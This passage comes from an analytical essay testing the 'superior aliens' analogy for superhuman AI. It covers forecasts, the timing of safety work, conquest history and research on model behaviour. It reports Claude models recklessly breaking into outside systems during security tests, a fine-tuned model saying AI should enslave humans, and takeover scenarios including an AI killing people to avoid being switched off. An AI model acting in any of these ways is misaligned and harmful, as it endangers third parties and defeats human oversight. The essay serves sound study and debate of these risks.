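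These objections show that the 10% is the probability of AGI rather than of the alien landing, though not that it is too high. Estimating the probability of the landing also requires at least two more estimates, one for AGI leading quickly to superhuman AI and one for that going badly. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, doubted that AGI in 2026 was more than 10% likely, or that doom was more than 10% likely if it came, which put the combined chance for the year below 1%. He still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on.

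Colbourn concedes in a footnote that humanity might not respond to the spacecraft, because people might "endlessly argue about whether the evidence is strong enough" for 10%, or flatly deny it. The comments on both posts support this. In 2022 people disputed his claim of an "increasingly broad consensus" that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. His main evidence was an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent writer and funder in the field, of more than 10% within 14 years. Colbourn estimated that this came to 6% or 7% within ten, and said the difference would hardly change what he did. He was right, since almost anyone who would act on 10% would also act on 7%. With a few weeks of 2026 left, the founders of Google DeepMind still speak of AGI as something to come. This barely counts against his forecast, because events with a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out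 of ten.

### Fifteen years of work

Starting early could reduce the chance that superhuman AI arrives before people are prepared. Suppose it has a 3% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, which gives it an even chance of arriving within about 23 years. Suppose also that preparing takes 15 years. The chance that it arrives before the work is finished is 1 − 0.97^*t*, where *t* is the number of years until the work is done. That chance is about 37% if people start now (*t* = 15) and about 53% if they start in ten years (*t* = 25).

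The difference of nearly 17 percentage points is the chance that superhuman AI arrives between year 15 and year 25, because people are unready either way if it comes sooner and ready either way if it comes later.

The example makes several assumptions, most of them doubtful. It assumes that the yearly chance never changes and that nobody learns anything about the date. It also assumes that preparation is worthless until it is complete and then works perfectly, although half-finished preparation would probably help. Finally, it assumes that the work takes 15 years however many people do it, that doing it doesn't affect when AI arrives, and that a year of work achieves the same amount whenever people do it.

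Ord's July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* described a problem he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind, or regulation, mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

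Suppose the first ten years of work produce only two years' worth of progress. People then still have 13 years of work to do, so they finish in year 23, and the chance of being caught unready is about 50%. The decade of effort has lowered that chance by three percentage points.

| Plan | Years until ready | Chance of being caught unready |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, and early work is as good as later work | 15 | 37% |
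| Spend ten years recruiting and training, which halves the time the work then takes | 17.5 | 41% |
| Start now, but the first ten years are worth five | 20 | 46% |
| Start now, but the first ten years are worth two | 23 | 50% |
| Start in ten years | 25 | 53% |

The case for urgency depends heavily on how useful early work is. Someone who thinks today's research will mostly address the wrong problems can accept the 3% and 15-year estimates and still see no urgency in funding it.

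The recruiting and training in the table come from the other half of Ord's essay, where he argued that some kinds of work are worth *more* when done early. These include choosing a better direction, because every later year benefits from it, and making lasting improvements to people's skills or an organisation. They also include building up a field, where he thought an hour spent bringing people in might well yield a hundred hours of work later. (The halving in the table is an invented figure.) Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this factor, since the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

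Early research on specific problems can still be useful indirectly, by showing whether a danger is real or by making the subject respectable enough to attract other academics. This is roughly what happened after 2014, when a small field grew and governments set up institutes. Much of the technical work from those years may have been aimed at the wrong systems, but people came to understand the problem by doing it.

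### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and then became chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, made the remark about Mars that Harris called a non sequitur. The fullest version is in Splinter's early 2015 interview, *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Hundreds of years from now, he said, Mars might be crowded and polluted and people might be dying there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know how to work productively on something so far off.

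People usually repeat only the bare comparison, which Fortune (2016) reported from a conference in San Francisco the following year. On its own, it suggests Ng was saying only that the danger was distant. The longer version is also about nearsightedness, and it is the better argument. Ng told the same conference that he didn't object to others starting committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

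Russell's main reply is the point about lead time that Harris had also made. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) illustrates it with a hypothetical large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Russell thought people would start a worldwide emergency project rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take. He also answered the Mars comparison by pointing out that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are putting enormous resources into making AI more capable. He argued that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

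The asteroid is a doubtful illustration because, like the aliens in the message, it is definitely coming, and on a known date. Astronomers also know roughly how to deflect an asteroid, so the example assumes that early work can be well aimed, which is what Ng was questioning.

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the asteroid comparison on these grounds in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020). He thought Russell was asking for much more than he let on. In the book, Russell estimated that superintelligence was about eighty years away and approvingly quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem and nobody to panic. But Russell also wanted the whole field, including the makers of route planners and trading programs, to switch to his design, in which machines are uncertain about what people want. Hanson thought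 Russell hadn't made "a remotely sufficient case" for so large a change.

Hanson compared AI to a warning that some sort of "thing" would "interact" with us in some way at some future time, and that we'd slowly learn more and know a lot more about it a decade beforehand. He didn't think it resembled an asteroid due in 2069. He also compared it to a warning in the year 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons, which would have come far too early to be much use. Engineers have nearly always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures. Future AI might, for example, consist of many narrow services, none of which acts on a global scale. When a warning is this vague, Hanson thought it usually best to gather general resources and wait.

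This objection is better than the one about Mars, and it was strong against an eighty-year timeline. A scholar in 1500 who took the warning seriously would have done best to support the study of nature in general, and any plan for arms control would have been worthless. But gathering resources is a form of preparation. If the resources include people trained to think about the problem, Hanson's advice looks a lot like Ord's, and in the table that plan does nearly as well as starting perfectly targeted research immediately.

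Hanson's advice to wait also had a time limit. He expected people to know much more by about ten years before the event, and he wanted them to start preparing once they had concrete designs to work on. Companies now sell general-purpose AI systems to the public, and researchers can test them for the failures that Russell described, though later systems may be quite different. If superhuman AI is ten years away or less, the waiting period that Hanson recommended has ended.

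Ng's position has also changed. In 2015 he objected that the work was premature. In a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, he put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him in September 2026 calling such warnings "much more science fiction than science". He also accused the industry of stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. His 2023 estimate implies that there is hardly anything to work on, which needs a different kind of answer from the objection that the work is premature.

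### Small chances of enormous harm

Many people are rightly suspicious of arguments that multiply a small probability by an enormous loss. In a story philosophers tell, a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to repay the contents of your wallet many times over tomorrow. When you say you don't believe him, he raises the offer. If you decide only by multiplying the probability by the payoff, some offer will always be large enough to make you hand over the wallet, however little you trust him. Anyone could extract money from you in the same way by describing a big enough catastrophe.

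The stakes in the AI debate can grow almost as freely as the mugger's offer. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that the expected number of sentient beings in civilisation's future is vast. If all of them count, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh almost anything people could do for those alive today.

Pessimism about the risk tends to weaken this argument, as Thorstad (2022) shows in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*. In the simplest model, every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r* of ending humanity. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth *fv*, whatever *r* is. A larger *r* means that the cut prevents more danger now, but also that humanity is more likely to perish in some later century, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk is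 worth only *v*, the value of one extra century. For the cut to have astronomical value, the risk has to fall a long way after a dangerous period, the "time of perils" in Thorstad's title.

We can decide whether to prepare for superhuman AI without settling any of this, because the benefit to people already alive is reason enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it kills all 8 billion of them, and that 15 years of safety work would remove a tenth of that danger. At $550 million a year, a generous estimate of the whole field's spending in 2025, the work would cost $8.25 billion and save 8 million lives on average, or about $1,000 a life. US government agencies consider a safety rule worthwhile at around $13 million per death prevented. Even if the work removed only a thousandth of the danger, it would cost about $100,000 a life.

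At Ng's figure of one in 10 million, the same programme saves 80 lives on average, at about $100 million each, and isn't worth the money. It would break even at a risk of roughly one in a million. So Ng is consistent in opposing it, and he disagrees with people like Hinton about the probability, not about how to treat small probabilities.

The probabilities that worried people give aren't small. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported in September 2026 that a safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance at over 10% within ten years. That is at least a million times Ng's figure, for a period a tenth as long. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on a much lower probability, arguing that nobody can reasonably put the chance of superintelligence within five years below 1%, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive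 it for long. People take precautions against 1% risks all the time, and the mugger's trick works only on probabilities too small for anyone to check against experience.

The calculation can still easily justify very large sums. If spending rose to $400 billion a year, about what the four big technology companies invested in 2025, and everything else stayed the same, the programme would cost $750,000 a life and still pass the American test. But nobody has measured how much danger any amount of safety work removes, and the one-tenth reduction in the example is made up. Money spent on AI also can't go to preventing pandemics or nuclear war, and delaying a useful technology could lead to deaths too. The calculation can show that superhuman AI deserves serious effort at a 1% risk, but it is a poor guide to how much effort as long as one of the numbers is a guess.

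### Whether it is still decades

In the analogy by Hawking and colleagues, the aliens arrive in "a few decades", which matched expert opinion in 2014. That July, Ord used a survey of 174 respondents, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among leading researchers in the group was 2050.

Forecasts in late 2026 range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because they are about different things. Shane Legg of DeepMind forecasts "Minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports his latest figures and calls the 65% provisional. Legg had settled on 2028 as his date for even odds by 2009, according to the discussion under Colbourn's 2022 post.

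Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Earlier in 2026 he said AGI was three to five years away, and he now expects it within three.

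For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about something even more demanding. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The table adds two forecasts from Forethought's essay, one by Ord and one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led work on the scenario *AI 2027*.

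| Forecaster | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028, with a 65% chance |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | In two to three years |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
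| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it comes this century |

Only the last three describe anything close to superhuman AI, and their medians are 4, 12 and more than 20 years away. Forecasts of superintelligence itself are even vaguer. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% range for it runs from 2027 to 2195.

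The panel's dates are the easiest to reconcile with "decades", but its members have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, though experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies, who have an obvious interest in creating excitement, were mostly a little too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. Nobody has shown that this pattern holds over longer periods, but if it did, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine. The panel members' recent errors are a reason to move their dates somewhat earlier, although they don't show that the panel is wrong about 2047.

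Forecasts of AGI have mostly moved earlier. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who noticed that expecting AGI in 10 to 20 years used to count as a short timeline and now counts as a long one. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five. Yet Ord's own median of 2038 is almost the same as the 2040 that experts gave in 2014. If that date is about right, "a few decades" was a fair description in 2014, and about half of that time has now passed.

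"Decades" is therefore now the cautious end of informed opinion about superhuman AI, and repeating the 2014 message unchanged gives an out-of-date estimate. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out superhuman AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. A similar message about aliens would alarm people more than the original, though it would leave open whether any were coming.

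Shorter timelines weaken the claim that preparation is premature, but they also make long preparation less likely to finish in time. Suppose Colbourn's 10% applied to superhuman AI and held for every year. If people began 15 years of work now, there would be a 79% chance of AI arriving before they finished, and waiting ten years to start would raise that to 93%. Waiting makes a bigger difference for a measure that takes three years, such as a law on testing or a plan for responding to accidents, because the chance rises from 27% to 75%. The commenter under *Broad Timelines* who argues that most people should concentrate on short timelines also thinks that work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early.

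Ord worries about focusing too much on preparing for early AI. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results, such as writing a book or founding a research field, keeps about 80% of its expected value. He wants governments and universities to do more in case AI comes early, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk are neglecting slower projects that would help if it comes late.

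## Whether superhuman AI would be superior and strange in the way aliens would

People should treat superhuman AI like the announced aliens only if it would be dangerous for similar reasons, however soon it arrives. The analogy's only explanation of the danger is the word "superior", which can suggest three things. The aliens would be more capable than people, so they would usually get what they wanted. Their aims would probably be unfamiliar, so people would struggle to predict them. And anyone who grew up on invasion films may assume that the aliens would want to hurt us.

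A being can have one of these qualities without the others. A chess grandmaster is far more capable than a beginner but has the same aim. A wasp has aims we don't share and may well attack us, but it is too weak for governments to need a plan for it.

### Why capability alone causes concern

Four years before the 2014 article, Hawking made a blunter comparison about real aliens. Associated Press' *Stay home ET. Stephen Hawking* (2010) reports that in a television documentary he likened a visit from extraterrestrials to the landing of Columbus, which he said had gone badly for Native Americans. He thought that trying to communicate with aliens could be too risky. But Columbus had good ships and also wanted gold and land, and he took slaves. Hawking imagined aliens with similar motives, as "nomads, looking to conquer and colonize". His comparison therefore can't show that capability is dangerous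 without bad intentions.

The physicist Sean Carroll agreed with Hawking in a blog post, *Hawking: Beware the Alien Menace!*, but didn't think the aliens needed to be conquerors to be dangerous. He wrote that they might wipe us out "almost without noticing", as people have done to countless species.

Gorillas are the usual example of a species at the mercy of a more intelligent one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. Russell calls this the gorilla problem and applies it to both robots and aliens. He adds that, about ten million years ago, the gorillas' ancestors accidentally created the line that led to humans.

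People harmed gorillas by clearing forests for farms and mines and by hunting for meat, mostly without intending to harm the species. Mountain gorillas have since increased from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them. The gorillas had little influence over either the decline or the recovery. Greater capability explains why one species' fate depends on another, but not what the more capable species will do.

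Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do, so a more powerful machine would prevail whenever its objectives conflicted with ours. He expects conflict because people leave things out when they state a goal, as King Midas did. In *Human Compatible* he imagines people asking a machine to stop the oceans becoming more acidic. It invents a catalyst that restores the water's chemistry but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The machine does this without hostility, while pursuing a familiar aim that people gave it.

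Even well-meaning aliens might harm us. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted possible encounters by their effect on people. They argued that any aliens who could reach us would probably be far more advanced, so the outcome would depend mostly on what the aliens wanted. Selfish aliens might destroy us for our resources, but so might aliens who valued every life equally, if they could support more lives with those resources. Others might wish us well but harm us by accident, for example by bringing a disease or releasing an AI they had failed to control.

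Baum and colleagues gave no probabilities, and warned that a long list of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. But their analysis shows that hostility is the wrong thing to argue about, because proving that a superhuman AI bears us no ill will would rule out only one of several ways it could do harm.

### What happened when unequal societies met

Human history offers better evidence than imaginary aliens, although everyone involved belonged to the same species. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) examined three conquests that look impossible given the forces involved. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and defeated an empire of several million people within about two years. Francisco Pizarro reached the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor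 hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, sometimes from enemies with more cannons than he had.

Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can quickly take over a large part of the world with technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better". He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home, even though they knew the country far better. He thinks the Europeans also had the advantage of experience, because they had done this kind of thing before in places such as the Canary Islands and the coast of Africa, and their opponents hadn't. A superhuman AI might therefore need only a moderate advantage in planning and persuasion, rather than miraculous weapons.

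The small numbers are misleading, though. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo calls it a "blatant falsehood" that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. The people of Tlaxcala, a state that had held out against the Aztecs for decades, first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. They supplied tens of thousands of warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies when he made his final assault on the Aztec capital.

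In Carballo's account, the Tlaxcaltecs misread what the Spaniards wanted, but they weren't fools or traitors. A dominant city in their region taxed its subjects and left their politics and religion largely alone, so the Tlaxcaltecs expected to benefit from the fall of the Aztecs. But Spain was building an empire it would control directly. The Tlaxcaltecs kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, while other allies did worse. This is the best historical case for taking unfamiliar aims seriously, because the Spaniards couldn't have won by force without allies who misunderstood them.

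It also suggests that a struggle with superhuman AI might not simply be people against machines. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers ending up in charge. A government that hands decisions to an AI in order to beat a rival would be in roughly Tlaxcala's position.

Disease further complicates the comparison. An expedition sent in 1520 to replace Cortés brought smallpox to Mexico, and it reached the Aztec capital within five months. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, a medical review, estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million of the region's 25 million people in six months. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* reports estimates that the native population across the Americas fell by 75% to 95% in total. Killings and terrible living conditions contributed too,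 and nobody knows how much of the loss each disease caused.

Barnett and other critics told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's success supports Kokotajlo, because plague played no part in it. But Afonso set out to hold ports and never tried to rule the empires behind them, so his was also the least ambitious of the three conquests.

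Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI. He also says that the conquistadors had few failures compared with their successes, which is too generous. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the expedition that brought the smallpox, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived to reach Mexico eight years later. His men came from the same country as Cortés's and had much the same technology, but they didn't find a rich, divided empire with discontented subjects. Better technology therefore didn't guarantee victory, even against much poorer societies.

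Peaceful contact killed people as well, since visitors didn't need to be hostile or clever to spread disease. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, gathered records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. The epidemics caused more than 11,000 deaths, three-quarters of them from measles, influenza and malaria. Death rates fell the longer a society had been in peaceful contact with outsiders.

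An AI carries no germs, so the worst single cause of disaster in the Americas has no direct counterpart, and Columbus is a worse guide to AI than Hawking's audience might have thought. But the Aztecs and the Spaniards were equally intelligent, whereas superhuman AI would by definition be more capable than people. The history shows that a small advantage can be enough to win when the weaker side is divided, but it isn't evidence of what a much larger advantage would do.

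### Which dangers carry over

In *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), the blogger Grace Kind lists seven existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and seven risks of suffering on a vast scale that an alien arrival could bring. She draws many of these risks from the way people treat other species. She considers the comparison with AI flawed, mainly because people can shape AI, and thinks most of the risks are unlikely even for aliens. The table combines overlapping items.

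| Danger on Kind's list | Would it apply to superhuman AI? |
|---|---|
| Destroying or degrading our habitat through mining, pollution or remaking the planet | Yes, if AI ran industry on a huge scale without regard for people |
| Killing people deliberately, from malice, competition or caution | Caution is the likeliest motive, because people might switch the AI off |
| Killing or mistreating people through indifference, incompetence or misunderstanding | Yes, though misunderstanding is less likely in a system that knows our languages |
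| Wrecking a planet or solar system for energy or military exercises | Only with technology far beyond today's |
| Spreading alien diseases | Not by contagion, but an AI could design a disease or help somebody else to |
| Exploiting people for labour, experiments or bodily products | Perhaps for a while. A system that outperforms people would have less and less use for their labour |
| Breaking down human bodies for materials or energy | Only as an extreme case of indifference |
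| Causing shortages by competing for resources or withholding them | Yes. AI already needs land and electricity |
| Taking away people's control over their own future | Yes. This is the gorillas' position, and it could happen without violence |
| Changing human bodies or minds into alien forms | Possibly, if the AI cared about something close to people but not quite people |
| Torturing people out of sadism | There is little reason to expect it |

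The dangers that apply most clearly to superhuman AI require only a very capable system that gives people too little weight, while those that apply least depend on biology or cruelty. Kind similarly thinks it is too human-centred to expect deliberate torture from truly foreign aliens, which would require them to take an interest in us.

Losing control of the future is the hardest outcome to judge, because it might not feel like a disaster. A superhuman AI could keep everyone healthy and entertained while making all the important decisions. Some people would accept that, much as some would welcome wise aliens. But people might never be able to regain control, so even those who expect the AI to treat them well have a reason to prepare.

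### The case that AI will be familiar

The argument so far has treated AI's aims as unknown, but Barnett thinks people can say more about them. He expects AIs to be "born directly into our society" and to fill roles that people have designed for them. Because developers train them on human data, he expects them to be fluent in our languages and to share many of our concepts. He also expects customers to want AIs they can trust, and companies to inspect their models and select the ones that behave well. He imagines AIs working beside people everywhere and offering friendship to hundreds of millions of them. Barnett presented this as a prediction, not an argument, and said that plenty could still go wrong.

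Hanson similarly expects developers and markets to make AIs that think and act roughly as people do, because AIs have "to fit smoothly into our many roughly-human-shaped social roles". Laws and social pressure would then restrain AIs as they restrain people. He accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, or treating it as a member of a hostile out-group merely because it is different.

Hanson also thinks people overestimate how much they have in common with future humans. Values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, and he attributes this mostly to competition and chance, not to better reasoning. If values keep changing, our descendants may seem as strange to us as any machine. Someone who fears AI because its values are unfamiliar should then fear those descendants too, but hardly anybody does.

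In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the human economy will have human values. Many different motives can produce the behaviour a role requires. A spy, for example, can be a punctual civil servant. Carlsmith also doubts that laws would restrain AIs that held most of the real power, since laws work on people partly because somebody stronger can enforce them. He adds that some differences do justify fear, and that it isn't bigoted to keep someone who likes murder away from your children.

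Carlsmith says that if our descendants' values would horrify us even after full reflection, we would have a reason to try to influence those values too, not a reason to relax about AI. He finds this conclusion uncomfortable, and thinks Hanson is right to worry about people who want to control the future too tightly.

Carlsmith's reply shows only that Hanson hasn't ruled out AIs with alien values, but that is enough for an argument about preparing. Even complete success in making AIs like people would be limited comfort, because some people, like Cortés, conquer others. The view that AIs will be familiar is reassuring only if they resemble decent people living under laws that work.

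A commenter on the essay raised a different objection to the usual alien story, which is that the AIs may not be a single side. Clever people could in theory band together and defeat everybody else, but they don't, because they have no common cause. AIs with different jobs and owners might not have one either. Another commenter replied that this helps us only if many of the AIs are reliably on our side, and that otherwise the result could be much the same for us. The Spanish conquests in the Americas support this reply. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war, yet the empires they had invaded still fell.

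### The case that training produces alien aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make the strongest claims on the other side in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares explained their reasoning on the Clearer Thinking podcast, in the episode *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Modern AIs are grown "rather than crafted," he says. Developers write a training program that starts with more or less random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the system's score. Nobody writes the finished system or understands it in detail, so developers can't fix bad behavior by deleting a line of code.

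Training of this kind rewards behaviour, so it may leave a system with any drive that happened to produce good behaviour at the time. Soares compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to food that kept them healthy. Once people were able to, they invented foods like Oreos, which satisfy that taste without the same benefit to health. Similarly, evolution selected people for having children, but people invented birth control. An AI might be helpful today because its drives happen to lead to helpful behaviour, and it might satisfy those drives in unhelpful ways once it had more options.

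In Russell's account, the machine pursues the objective people gave it, but they specified it badly. In Soares's, people could specify the right objective and still get a system that cared about something else. Like Hawking, Soares expects people to die as a side effect of the system's projects, not because it hates them. He also finds little comfort in an AI that cares about us a little, because people cared about wolves a little and still bred them into dogs.

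The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that each generation of chatbots had behaved better than the last. Soares replied that this was no evidence either way, because a system that really wants to help and one that has strange drives would both do well in training, just as early humans would have had many children whether or not they cared about having them. He thinks the failures are more informative. Chatbots sometimes invent court cases for a legal brief even after the user has told them to admit ignorance. Soares suspects this comes from a drive to produce text like a real lawyer's, since an invented citation looks more like part of a real brief than "I don't know" does.

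The reply about training is sound within its limits, but if Soares counts failures as evidence for strange drives, he must also count fewer failures under equally hard tests as some evidence against them. He also predicted on the podcast that developers would eventually get rid of the invented cases. Any imperfect product has faults, so a fault doesn't show what the system would do with much more power. The sugar example shows that this kind of divergence is possible, but a single example can't show how likely it is, as Barnett's golden retriever illustrated.

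### How human-like today's models are

Experiments can test parts of both pictures, but only on systems that fall short of superhuman AI. The evidence that models share our concepts is fairly good. In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Du and colleagues (2025) showed models three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They used 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects to work out 66 dimensions on which the models seemed to compare things. Most of the dimensions made sense to people, such as whether something is an animal or a kind of food. The results resembled those from people who had done the same task, and partly matched patterns of human brain activity.

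Models match people less closely in the details. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with classic psychological data on how people sort 1,049 items into 34 categories. The models formed broadly the same categories, but they were much worse at reproducing people's sense of which members are typical, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

These studies support Barnett's prediction about concepts, but they provide little evidence about aims. An AI can understand honesty without aiming to be honest, just as a con artist can.

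Models can also reach familiar answers by unfamiliar methods. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers examined how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model's explanation was the standard school method of carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but developed its own way of doing it. People are also poor judges of their own thinking, like the readers who credited crime statistics for opinions that a metaphor had shifted. Still, an AI's account of itself is weak evidence about its aims. The study also shows that Soares exaggerates when he says that nobody knows what happens inside these systems, although understanding how a model does one sum is far from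 understanding its motives.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) provides striking evidence that an AI can develop drives nobody chose. The researchers further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the answers didn't mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples requested the same faulty code for a security class, so the code alone doesn't explain the result. The model had apparently learned something more general from giving people bad code without telling them.

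This is a strong example of Soares's point that training can have unintended results, but the results weren't very alien. A model that deceives its customers and then praises tyranny is behaving like a villain in a story, and there is evidence that this is close to what happened. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's models that drove the effect. The pattern was strongest when the models processed the words of morally dubious characters in their training text. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to restore the model. Both the bad character and the better one came from human writing. Training on human culture therefore makes a model's failures easier to recognise, but doesn't guarantee that it will pick up the parts of the culture we would want.

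Other failures are harder to recognise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when the researchers required consistent success over repeated tries and close variants of each question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

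The exam shows that models' abilities are uneven in a way that people's usually aren't, though it can't show how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from known failures. A person who can do expert mathematics can nearly always read a simple picture. Russell made a similar point in 2022, when he argued that there will be no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. This unevenness is a reason to doubt that today's models are superior in the sense the analogy requires, but not a reason to think they are harmless, because a system could be bad at pictures and very good at breaking into computers.

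Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models caused real harm without apparent hostility, by breaking into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. People shared the blame, and Anthropic had an interest in the mildest explanation because it was assessing its own products. Even so, the models seem to have done what their testers asked with too little regard for anyone else, which is much closer to Hawking's flooded anthill than to Hinton's invasion fleet.

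Hostility therefore has the least support of any part of the alien picture. The villainous answers in Betley's experiment came from a model researchers had trained to give people harmful code, and further training on a few hundred examples undid the change. Strangeness has partial support. Today's models share many of our concepts and all of our major languages, but they can work in unfamiliar ways, fail where people wouldn't, and acquire tendencies their makers neither chose nor foresaw. Superhuman AI would be more capable than us by definition, and the gorilla example shows why that matters even without ill will.

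Nothing was known about the aliens in the 2014 message except their power and arrival date. Superhuman AI would be more like a visitor who has read nearly everything we have written and answers in perfect English. When we ask what this visitor wants, it gives a reassuring answer, but nobody can fully check whether it is true.

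## The objection that AI is built by people

AI will arrive only if people build it, and its makers can inspect, train and alter it, whereas an alien civilisation would arrive whatever humanity did, with aims nobody on Earth had helped form. In *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion*, Kind gave this as her main reason for calling the analogy flawed. It is probably the first difference most people think of.

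The objection contains three separate claims:

1. People can shape the system.
2. People can delay it, or decline to build it.
3. Somebody is responsible for it.

The fact that people build AI does not automatically mean that they can shape it or delay it, or that anyone is responsible for it. People also built the global banking system, but in 2008 few of them understood its risks and none could have stopped the crisis alone. If people can shape AI, though, they can make it less dangerous. If they can delay it, they partly decide when it arrives. And if somebody is responsible for it, the duty to prepare falls first on them, and only then on humanity in general.

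### What Russell's book concedes

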